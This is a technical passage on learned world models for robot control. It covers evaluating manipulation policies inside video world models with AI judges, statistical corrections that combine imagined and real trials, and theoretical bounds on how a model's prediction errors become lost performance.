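| Compression | A number from 0 to 255 per frame | Size and quality of every encoded video | Less data at the same quality | A poor setting still produces a video |
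| Fusion | Beam power and one shape setting | Records of past runs, plus a few live ones | High pressure without tearing | Preset limits and a lower-level controller |
| openpilot | Steering and acceleration | Recorded driving, plus reports from users | Drive as a person would | The driver, and an older speed controller by default |
| Bin-picking planner | A small arm movement | One result per pick | More objects per hour without more damage | The existing direct policy |

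When a system has only a few settings to choose from, its training set can cover most of the possible actions, which leaves fewer model errors for a planner to exploit. Frequent feedback lets engineers correct the model, and a measurable objective lets them notice when the system isn't helping, as in the cooling trial's easiest conditions. The protections limit the harm from most mistakes, although the fusion run shows that they need to be tested together with the controller.

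These conditions don't guarantee success, and the published cases are a biased sample, since companies rarely announce a controller that made things worse. The cases also don't prove that a world model was necessary, because a narrow, well-measured problem is easier for a direct policy too.

Machine-learned weather forecasting has even better feedback. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run such a model operationally since 2025, and forecasters can compare each prediction with the weather that followed, measuring the error for each region and each number of days ahead. But the forecasting system doesn't choose actions, and the weather doesn't respond to its forecasts, so a good forecasting record doesn't test for model exploitation.

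### How far this supports general video models

The three cases with measured gains provide little evidence about how a general video model would perform in homes or on streets. Those models predicted temperatures, encoding statistics and plasma measurements. None had to recognise an unfamiliar object or predict what a person would do next, and the cooling model was linear. Openpilot operates in an open environment with a policy trained entirely in generated video, but the published evidence consists of simulator tests and drivers' preferences. It does establish that such a policy can go into a product that people use under supervision. Finding out whether it drives better than the same policy trained another way would require a comparison on the road, with takeovers and crashes counted for both.

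The cooling planner is the nearest precedent for the bin-picking arm, because it also compared actions at run time. But it had 30 seconds for each decision, and a small change in a fan's speed produces a small change in temperature. The arm has to act much faster, and a small change in its grasp can make the pick fail. Unlike driving companies, the engineers can measure success on every pick and return to the direct policy at any time. They could start by letting the planner handle tins in a few bins per shift while the direct policy handles the rest.

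## Using a world model to test a control policy

A trial of the bin-picking planner would take about 290 real picks per system, and the engineers may have ten versions of a policy to choose from. They could run all ten in a world model and test only the most promising ones on the real arm. Published evidence suggests that this works for finding weak versions but is much less reliable for choosing between two good ones or estimating how often either will succeed on the line.

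### Running a trial inside the model

The procedure has four steps:

1. The engineers take the first camera image of a real episode, with the arm's starting position and the instruction.
2. The policy chooses a movement from that image. The world model predicts the next images, and the policy uses them to choose its next movement.
3. A judge watches the generated video and scores it. The judge can be a person, a vision-language model or part of the world model itself.
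4. The engineers average the scores over many starting scenes, then use the averages to rank the policies or to estimate their real success rates.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated all four steps. Their world model learned from the DROID recordings and generates three camera views at about 15 frames per second. Each imagined episode lasts 30 seconds, and GPT-4o scores it from 0 to 5. They ran 4,186 episodes, equivalent to about 35 hours of robot time, and report using 100 GPU hours. This saves robot time and human work, since nobody has to reset a scene.

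Some tests are open-loop and replay, in the world model, actions that the policy chose on a real robot. The policy never reacts to the model's mistakes, so agreement with reality is easier to reach. A replay also can't test a new policy until that policy has run on the real robot.

### Reported agreement with reality

Most of these tests report a Pearson correlation, $r$, which is 1 when the imagined scores, plotted against the real ones, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

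Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies from RoboArena's real-robot comparisons. The imagined scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

Runway, which sells video-generation models, ran a similar test. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) used eight RoboArena policies and had about ten people grade each imagined episode. The correlation was 0.95. The graders identified the best and worst policies correctly but put some of the other six in the wrong order. Runway was testing its own product, though it does state that the test covers rankings and not absolute success rates.

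*dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.918 for five tasks on a real two-armed robot. Its correlations of 0.910 on LIBERO and 0.927 on RoboTwin are with a physics simulator. The real success rates come from 30 episodes, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and even a perfect world model would not match it exactly.

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlation as high and reports that its model preserves rankings across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran one of the test suites with three policies and reports that the suite has 17 tasks with 10 starting images each. The real success rates come from previously published trials, so the comparison is by task, not by episode.

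Rankings from two other early systems, WorldEval and one from the humanoid robot maker 1X, were checked against real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that WorldEval converts a policy's behaviour into a code that drives the video model. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites 1X's 2025 report among studies in which simulated and real rankings correlated well.

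The table adds two tests from work discussed earlier. One is a replay test and the other, WorldFailBench, uses a simulator as its reference.

| Test | Policies | Tasks or scenes | Reference | Closed loop? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena scenes, 4,186 imagined episodes | RoboArena leaderboard | Yes | 0.989 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena scenes, 1,450 imagined episodes | Real RoboArena scores | Yes | 0.95 |
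| Li and colleagues | Several designs | 5 real tasks | Success rates from 30 real episodes | Yes | 0.918 |
| Quevedo and colleagues | Several versions and sizes | 17 tasks in one suite | Published real success rates | Yes | Described as high |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 RoboArena sessions | The same policies on real robots | No, replay | 0.983 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 20 RoboTwin tasks | 5,000 simulator episodes | Yes | 0.597 for the best of seven models |

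The last figure is much lower partly because Zhang and colleagues use a harder test. They calculate the correlation across five policies within each task and then average over tasks, whereas Jeon and colleagues pool all the scenes first. Three of the five policies are also the same design trained on different amounts of data. The harder test is closer to the engineers' problem of comparing similar policies on one job.

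### What WMBench's 324,000 rollouts are

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest number of simulated policy rollouts in this field. Its abstract describes using a benchmark called WMBench to analyze more than 324,000 rollouts paired with real robot executions. That figure counts short video clips, which people joined into longer episodes before grading them, rather than separate policy tests.

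Ma and colleagues sampled the pieces from world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a competition. They chained 20 to 30 pieces into each full episode, which gives roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Three people then graded each one:

- 3 if it ended as the real episode did and looked right;
- 2 if it ended correctly but had visible faults;
- 1 if it looked right but ended wrongly;
- 0 if it failed on both counts.

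The paper describes the episodes as closed-loop interactions between a policy and a world model, but *GigaWorld-1 / WMBench* (2026), a set of independent reading notes, describes them as replays of recorded actions. In either case, the grade measures whether a generated episode ends like its real counterpart, not whether the model gives each policy the right success rate. Ma and colleagues define the correlation between real and imagined success rates as their main target, but according to the notes, they never report it.

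The grades are still useful for choosing a world model. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the actions over a long episode matters more than visual realism. This conclusion follows partly from the grading scale, which ranks a correct outcome above a good-looking video, but other results do not. Models with more stable backgrounds tended to get lower grades (a rank correlation of −0.45), probably because a video in which nothing happens has a very stable background. The way a model receives its actions also mattered. Supplying them through cross-attention, a common design, gave a score of 0.162 for the accuracy of the arm's path, barely above the 0.158 for a model with no action input. Drawing them as maps aligned with the image raised the score to 0.353.

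### What a correlation of 0.99 leaves open

Suppose the engineers test five policies, including the direct policy and the planner, and get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Imagined success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version 1 | 10% | 32% | +22 |
| Early version 2 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| Early version 3 | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| Direct policy | 70% | 77% | +7 |
| Planner | 80% | 75% | −5 |

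The correlation is 0.99, but the imagined success rates are off by 12 percentage points on average, and they are higher for the direct policy than for the planner.

Correlation doesn't change when an error shifts all the scores equally or stretches them by the same factor. It also depends heavily on the policies with the highest and lowest scores. A model that distinguishes a policy scoring 10% from one scoring 80% will get a high correlation even if it can't separate 70% from 80%. If the engineers dropped the three early versions, the correlation for the remaining two would be −1.

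Eight policies are also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger population, the 95% interval around Runway's 0.95 would run from about 0.74 to 0.99. Runway's measure of ranking errors, 0.033, is an average over policies, so a small value can include a larger individual error. If scores run from 0 to 1, one swapped pair whose true scores differed by 0.13 could produce 0.033. Chen and colleagues describe the swapped policies as similar in performance, so the actual gaps may be smaller.

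A world model can predict a policy's average success rate correctly even when it gets individual episodes wrong. For example, if a policy succeeds in 70% of real episodes, a model could also predict success in 70% of episodes, but with the successes distributed at random. Its predictions would match reality in 58% of episodes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the correlation between predicted and real outcomes across episodes would be zero. The model could still rank policies perfectly, but it could not help an engineer find the layouts on which a policy fails.

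High agreement in familiar scenes doesn't guarantee agreement in new ones. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, then reran the policies in the world model. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the method could test policies for such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary scenes, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine. The result shows that the world model's ranking of the policies hardly changed, which would also happen if the model failed to reproduce whatever makes a mine difficult.

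### Errors by the judge

The judge can score an episode wrongly even when the world model predicts it correctly. When Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 episodes by hand, the scores from their judge, GPT-4o, were about one point out of five higher than a person's. GPT-4o sometimes scored an episode as a success or near-success when the scene had hardly changed.

If every policy gained exactly one point, the ranking would stay the same. In practice, a lenient judge helps bad policies most, because they have more failures to misjudge. Let $s$ be the success rate in the generated videos, $a$ the share of successes that the judge passes, and $b$ the share of failures that it passes by mistake. The measured success rate is

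$$a\,s + b\,(1 - s)$$

With $a$ at 95% and $b$ at 20%, a 10% policy scores 27.5%, a 70% policy scores 72.5% and an 80% policy scores 80%. The planner's 10-point gain shrinks to 7.5 points, so the engineers would need more episodes to detect it.

World models produce a similar pattern by showing grasps that fail in reality as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) replayed 240 action sequences from four policies and had people judge the videos, so an automatic judge could not have caused the bias. For the baseline models, the fitted line puts the imagined success rate at 0.919 times the true rate plus 8.7 percentage points, so a policy that never succeeds would score nearly 9%. DreamTrue's own model reduced the overall bias to 0.42 points, but its success rates for individual combinations of policy, task and difficulty were still off by 7.08 points on average.

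The scoring scale also affects the correlation. GPT-4o's scale in RoboWorld gives partial credit when the world model breaks down. If an object falls apart as the gripper touches it, which was a common fault, the policy gets 3 out of 5 for having reached it. This keeps the model's faults from counting fully against the policy, and it improves the ranking. With a plain success rate, the correlation falls from 0.989 to 0.901, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge it is 0.876. These lower figures are more relevant to engineers who need to know how many jars the policy will remove from the bin.

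Engineers can measure the judge's errors separately by having it score recordings of real picks with known outcomes. *PiL-World* (2026) has the same judges score the real and imagined attempts, then reports the absolute difference between the two success rates. A judge who is equally lenient with both won't create a false difference. This measure also shows when the imagined success rates are off by a constant amount, which a correlation would miss. The judge could still be more lenient with generated video, so testing it only on real recordings is not a complete check.

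### Selecting a policy that the model overrates

The more policies the engineers test, the more likely they are to pick one that benefits from the model's errors. Suppose they test 20 versions that all succeed in 70% of real picks, and the model's error varies between versions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top version will score about 79% in the model on average, so the engineers will seem to have nearly reached their 80% target without any real improvement. Running more imagined episodes won't help, because the error comes from the model itself and doesn't average out.

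The danger is greater when the policy was trained inside the world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o's judgments of generated videos as the reward for training robot policies. A policy trained this way can earn more reward by doing the task better, by exploiting the world model's errors, or by producing videos that the judge wrongly scores as successes. A test with the same world model and judge would count all three as progress.

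*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing whether a policy can exploit a model's visual faults, imagined contacts or reward errors. The survey adds that a model that fails this test may still be good enough to rank policies over short episodes. But *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that even the reliability of a ranking depends on which policies are tested. A model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that, like a planner, moves the arm into new situations.

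A second world model and a different judge would catch some of these errors, but two models trained on similar data may overrate the same grasps, so the final check has to use the real arm.

### Correcting the estimate with real trials

Engineers can combine many imagined episodes with a few real ones in a way that removes the model's average bias. They run the policy on $n$ real layouts and also run it in the world model from the same layouts. The average difference between these paired outcomes estimates the bias. They then run $N$ further imagined episodes and correct the mean:

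$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{imagined mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{mean real-minus-imagined difference}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the real outcome on paired layout $i$, $f_i$ is the imagined outcome on that layout, and $f_j$ is the outcome of an additional imagined episode. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, and Badithela and colleagues adapted it to robot testing under the name SureSim.

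Suppose the direct policy succeeds in 74% of 2,000 imagined episodes. On 100 paired layouts, it succeeds in 75% of the imagined episodes and 71% of the real ones. The corrected estimate is 74 + (71 − 75), or 70%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the model is, provided that the paired layouts are a random sample of the same bins as the others. Its precision depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the real and imagined outcomes of single episodes:

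$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}$$

If both success rates are about 70%, each outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.21 × (1 − $\rho$). The 100 real picks alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points. When $\rho$ is 0.7, the correction lowers it to 3.7 points, about what 150 real picks alone would give. When $\rho$ is 0.3, the correction raises it to 5.5 points, because the imagined outcomes add more noise to the paired differences than they remove. With these numbers, the correction helps only if $\rho$ is above about 0.53.

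A weight $\lambda$ on the imagined outcomes prevents this loss:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the mean of the real outcomes, $\bar{f}_N$ is the mean of the further imagined episodes, and $\bar{f}_n$ is the mean of the paired imagined episodes. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the real picks. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two imagined means differ only by chance. If real and imagined outcomes are equally variable, the best weight is $\rho/(1 + n/N)$.

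| Correlation between single episodes | Real picks only | Unweighted correction | Best weight | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points | 0.67 | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 4.6 points | 5.5 points | 0.29 | 4.4 points |
| 0 | 4.6 points | 6.6 points | 0 | 4.6 points |

A poor world model therefore gets little weight and does no harm. In practice, the engineers have to estimate $\rho$, and estimating it from the same 100 pairs can make the result look more precise than it is. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that relies on an estimated correlation and found that its intervals could miss the true mean more often than intended. Choosing the weight from a separate pilot avoids this. If $\rho$ is 0.5, a pilot of 50 pairs would estimate it to within about 0.2.

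### How much real testing this saves

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator instead of a learned world model, with 60 paired evaluations at a time:

- For a policy trained on one task, the correlation was about 0.7, and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval.
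- For π0, a general-purpose policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.
- For π0 on easier starting positions, the correlation was −0.05 and there was no saving. The policy's average real score was 0.98 out of 1, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict.

The last result matters late in a project. As a policy nears reliable performance, most episodes succeed in both the model and reality, and the few remaining failures are hard to predict individually.

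The correlation of 0.7 may also be too high to expect for single picks. For that policy, Badithela and colleagues averaged five real attempts per object and gave partial credit, which removes much of the chance variation. They also averaged simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. The engineers can likewise average imagined picks, which are easy to repeat, but each real pick either succeeds or fails. Real attempts from the same layout can end differently, so even a perfect world model would not reach a correlation of 1.

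Badithela and colleagues leave for future work whether learned world models reach useful correlations on paired episodes. The high correlations between policies in the first table don't show that they do, since a model can have those without any agreement on single episodes.

The benefit of extra imagined episodes levels off fairly soon. With $\rho$ at 0.7 and the unweighted correction, going from 2,000 episodes to an unlimited number would lower the standard error only from 3.7 to 3.5 points. Reducing it further would require more real picks or a better model.

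For the bin, the engineers could use the world model to drop the versions that score far below the rest, then run paired trials on two or three finalists. Each finalist needs its own pairs, because the model may overestimate one policy more than another. The real picks should also come after the selection, so that any luck that helped a version score well in the model doesn't carry over to its real results. If the engineers choose the layouts and the order of the systems as they would for a full trial, these picks can count towards the 290 that each system needs.

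## How prediction error becomes lost performance

A trial on the real arm shows how much a world model's errors reduce performance for one planner on one line. Mathematical bounds apply more generally, using the size of the error in a single prediction to limit how far the predicted success rate can be from the real one. For the bin-picking arm, these limits are mostly too loose to guarantee a gain, but deriving them shows which errors reduce performance most.

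### From one step to a whole pick

Let $p$ be the real distribution of the next state after some action, and $\hat p$ the model's. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - \hat p(s')|$$

The total variation distance between the model's predicted distribution and the real one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. If the distance is 0.002 and a jar has a 1% chance of slipping at a given step, the model's estimate of that chance is between 0.8% and 1.2%.

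Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. A bound on the success rate then follows in four steps:

1. Two distributions at a distance of $\varepsilon$ overlap by $1 - \varepsilon$. We can therefore imagine running the real arm and the model side by side, so that they reach the same next state with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
2. If they are in the same state, the policy chooses the same action in both, and the argument applies again.
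3. After $H$ steps, they have stayed together throughout with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^H$.
4. If they have stayed together, both succeed or both fail. The success rates can differ only by the probability that the two have separated.

With $S$ for the real success rate and $\hat S$ for the predicted one, this gives

$$|S - \hat S| \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon$$

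For a 50-step pick with $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the simple bound $H\varepsilon$ on the error is 10 percentage points, and the more exact bound is 9.5. Both are about as large as the gain the engineers hope for.

An error this large can occur. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) constructs a case that is easy to adapt to the bin. Suppose the real gripper never drops a jar it is holding, while the modeled gripper has a 0.2% chance of dropping it at each step and can't pick it up again. The real success rate is 100% and the predicted one is 90.5%. The errors add up because each one lowers the predicted success rate and nothing later in the pick reverses it. If the simulated arm could try again, the gap would shrink.

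Choosing between plans doubles the possible loss, because the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the chosen one. With the same $\varepsilon$, the chosen plan could be up to 19 points worse than the best one. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, the engineers would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0005.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy by its total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Kearns and Singh introduced a bound for this setting in 2002, now known as the simulation lemma. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model knows the rewards exactly, the real value $V$ and the predicted value $\hat V$ satisfy

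$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 99. The total reward can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100, so the lemma is almost uninformative even when every prediction is within one percentage point of the truth. The horizon is squared in the bound because an error can occur at any of roughly 100 steps, and each one can spoil the reward from all the steps that follow.

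Lobel and Parr found that part of this looseness comes from the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Their corrected bound is

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives about 50 for the same figures, and no smaller bound holds in every case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from training the model differently, not from better analysis.

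Other versions of the lemma relax its assumptions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends it to policies that use the whole history, such as earlier camera images, and to models that also mispredict the reward. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) is twice as loose, but it needs only the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This requirement is more realistic because, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess in practice.

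However, the average has to cover the planner's own movements, and the engineers' recordings come from the direct policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound that accounts for this difference. Suppose the model's error on the old policy's states is 0.002, the new policy acts differently 10% of the time, and the discount is 0.98 (a horizon of about 50 steps). The bound then permits an error of about 1,010 in predicted return, on a scale from 0 to 50, and nearly all of that error comes from the change of policy.

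All these bounds assume that each error in the predicted probabilities reduces performance as much as it could. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) starts from an exact formula in which an error matters only if it changes the expected value of the next state, which is also the idea behind value equivalence. But the formula requires the policy's true value function, which is unknown, so the paper replaces it with a worst case.

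### When small errors grow

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two predictions are. If a jar moves 10 mm and the model predicts exactly 10.1 mm, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted that the jar would end up on the floor. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the jar, it is 0.1 mm.

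Their bound depends on how quickly small differences grow. A system has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ if two nearby states, given the same action, end up at most $L$ times as far apart as they started. Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step error. After $k$ steps of a fixed sequence of actions, the error is at most $L$ times the error one step earlier, plus a new $\Delta$. Adding these up gives

$$\text{error after } k \text{ steps} \;\le\; \Delta\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) \;=\; \Delta\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

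The fraction applies when $L$ isn't 1. After 20 steps, the accumulated error can reach about 57 times the one-step error if $L$ is 1.1, but stays below 9 times if $L$ is 0.9. The table shows the largest possible error when each prediction is wrong by up to 0.5 mm.

| $L$ | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 mm | 4.4 mm | 5.0 mm |
| 1.0 | 2.5 mm | 10 mm | 25 mm |
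| 1.1 | 3.1 mm | 29 mm | 582 mm |

Asadi and colleagues don't discuss contact, but their formula suggests why it is so hard to predict. Suppose the chance of a lift falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the fingertip moves 4 mm, and a lifted jar ends up 200 mm from where it would have stayed. A fingertip error of 1 mm then changes the chance of a lift by 25 points, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 50 mm, so $L$ is 50 at that step. A single step of contact can therefore multiply the error by 50, while 40 steps of free movement with an $L$ of 1.1 multiply it by at most about 45. If the grasp switches from holding to slipping at an exact position, no finite $L$ exists.

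The bound holds with the smaller of the world's Lipschitz constant and the model's, and developers can limit the model's during training. Limiting it probably helps little with physical contact, because a model whose predictions change smoothly can't reproduce a sudden slip, so its one-step error $\Delta$ would be large there.

Errors shrink toward zero in stable systems. The air temperature in Google's data centre tends to settle at a level set by the fans and the cooling water, so a wrong prediction of today's temperature matters less with each step. Feedback can make other systems behave this way. If the arm corrects a tenth of its distance from the target at each step, a 1 mm position error becomes 0.9 mm, then 0.81 mm.

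The bound from Asadi and colleagues doesn't account for this benefit because it covers only a fixed sequence of actions. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures how much the policy and model together shrink a difference between states at each step. With a discount of 0.99, its bound is about 11 times smaller when differences shrink by 10% per step than when they stay the same size. The bound assumes that reward changes gradually with the state, which fits a reward based on distance from a target better than one based on whether a jar breaks.

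### How search finds the model's errors

Picking the best of many plans inflates the winner's score in the same way as picking the best of many policies. Suppose a planner considers 100 plans that all really succeed 70% of the time. The model's prediction for each plan is off by a random amount, independent of the others, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The planner chooses the highest prediction, which on average is

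$$q + \sigma z_N = 70 + 10 \times 2.51 \approx 95$$

Here $q$ is the true success rate in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $z_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With only eight plans, $z_N$ is 1.42 and the prediction is 84%. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so a hundred of them would behave more like a smaller number of independent plans.

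The planner is overconfident here but loses no performance, because every plan is equally good. If the plans' true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around 70%, the chosen plan actually succeeds about 76% of the time. With a perfect model, the planner would choose a plan that succeeds about 83% of the time. Random errors of equal size across plans therefore remove much of the benefit of planning, but on average the chosen plan is still no worse than one picked at random.

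Planning does harm when the model is least accurate about the worst plans. This is likely because a recorded policy rarely tries bad movements, so the model has little data on their results. Suppose the planner compares 50 familiar grasps, which succeed 70% of the time and have prediction errors of 3 points, with 50 unusual grasps, which succeed 50% of the time and have errors of 15 points. It will choose an unusual grasp about 85% of the time. The predicted success rate of its choices will be about 84%, but the actual rate will be about 53%, below the 70% it would get by always choosing a familiar grasp.

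The worst-case form of the simulation lemma would protect against this, because it requires the error to be small for every action the planner could choose. However, nobody can check that requirement from the recordings.

### Short rollouts

One remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002, five steps add at most 1 percentage point of error to a predicted success rate, compared with nearly 10 for a whole pick.

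Janner and colleagues based a training method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), on this idea. It starts many short rollouts from real recorded states and trains the policy on the imagined results. It also runs the updated policy in the real environment, then retrains the model on what happened.

Their theory at first gave no reason to use the model at all. In their bound, each extra step of rollout saves at most $\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the change in the policy, but adds at least $2\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$. The best rollout length is therefore zero. This is because the bound assumes that the model fails badly whenever the policy changes. When Janner and colleagues measured the model's error on new policies, it grew more slowly than that, especially with more training data. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the measured error on the new policy's states, another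 step after the first $k$ improves the revised bound as long as

$$\varepsilon_{m'} < \gamma^k\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

In tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps on one task to match the performance that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million. Giving the other method as many training updates per real step didn't close the gap. On the hopping task, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The trained policy's predicted and real rewards on that task agreed closely, so policies don't always exploit a model when rollouts are short. According to the textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions often use 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones but still need the real ones to limit the effect of the model's bias.

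However, a short rollout ends before the outcome is known. A planner that looks five steps ahead in a 50-step pick needs a separate estimate of whether the pick will succeed from there. If that estimate is wrong, the planner can choose badly even when its predictions are perfect, as in the earlier experiment with an exact simulator.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also lower the scores of plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. In the example with 50 unusual grasps, suppose the engineers know the standard deviation of each prediction's error. Subtracting one standard deviation from every prediction raises the real success rate from 53% to about 66%, and subtracting two raises it to nearly 70%. But the penalty also rejects good grasps. An unusual grasp that succeeds 85% of the time would score 55 on average after the larger penalty, below a familiar grasp's 64.

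Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. Their method, MOPO, trains a policy entirely from recordings and gives it a reduced reward in the model:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. If $u$ is never below the true error, the policy's total reduced reward in the model is at most its real total reward. A policy is therefore a real improvement if its total reduced reward in the model exceeds the old policy's real total reward.

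The penalty needed for the guarantee is large. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels nearly all of the maximum reward for a step. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses this type of penalty to train policies for real robots, but leaves $\lambda$ for developers to tune. Lowering it makes the policy less conservative but gives up the guarantee.

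Nobody can supply the required $u$, which Yu and colleagues call an oracle, so in practice they replace it with the variance that their learned models predict. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes these substitutes as heuristics based on an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the data. Such models can all make the same wrong prediction, for instance if the recordings they learned from contain too few failed grasps.

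MOReL, developed at the same time as MOPO, uses a hard limit, ending the imagined episode when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. For the bin, a hard limit might suit glass jars, which one bad step can break, while a gradual penalty might suit tins.

### Replanning and new data

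Frequent replanning stops position errors from building up while the arm moves. If $L$ is 1.1 and each prediction is wrong by up to 0.5 mm, the arm could end up 29 mm from where the model expects after 20 steps without a new image. Replanning from a new image every five steps limits the gap to about 3 mm, plus any error in reading the image.

The planner still has to compare plans by their predicted results several steps ahead, and replanning doesn't make those predictions more accurate. It also can't undo damage, such as a broken jar. Each time the planner replans, it repeats the search, which adds computing time and creates another chance to choose a movement whose predicted result is better than its real one.

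Retraining the model on data from the planner's own actions corrects errors where the planner exploits them. If the model overrates a grasp, the arm tries it and fails, and the failure becomes a training example. After retraining, the planner may find a different overrated grasp, so the engineers have to repeat the process. Each round requires real picks and may break some objects.

The actions the planner chooses most often are also a narrow sample of those available, and the model trained on similarly narrow data was the worst of the three in Google's cooling trial. The engineers should therefore vary some of the planner's actions.

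### Does a capable policy already contain a world model?

The bounds so far show that an accurate model leads to good decisions. In the opposite direction, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can recover an approximate world model from the choices of a sufficiently general agent, even if its developers never trained it to predict anything.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The rules don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then, for the real probability $P$ of any transition, the recovered probability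 $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a grasp lifts a jar 70% of the time. The agent can commit either to getting at most $k$ lifts in 100 attempts or to getting more than $k$, and its first action shows which it chose. A competent agent will bet on more than 40 lifts but not on more than 90. It will switch at a value of $k$ near 70, which shows about how often the grasp works.

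The recovered model can be quite rough. With an $n$ of 101 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error on a 70% probability can be nearly 7 points. Reducing that to 0.2 points, the accuracy used in the 50-step example above, would require an agent competent at goals with more than 100,000 steps. The error can be proportionally larger for rare events. If a fault occurs once in 200 attempts, its probability is 0.5%, but the permitted error is about 1 point. Because this error is larger than the probability itself, the agent may have learned nothing about the fault.

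In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models that were accurate on average from agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem's assumptions exclude such agents. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model.

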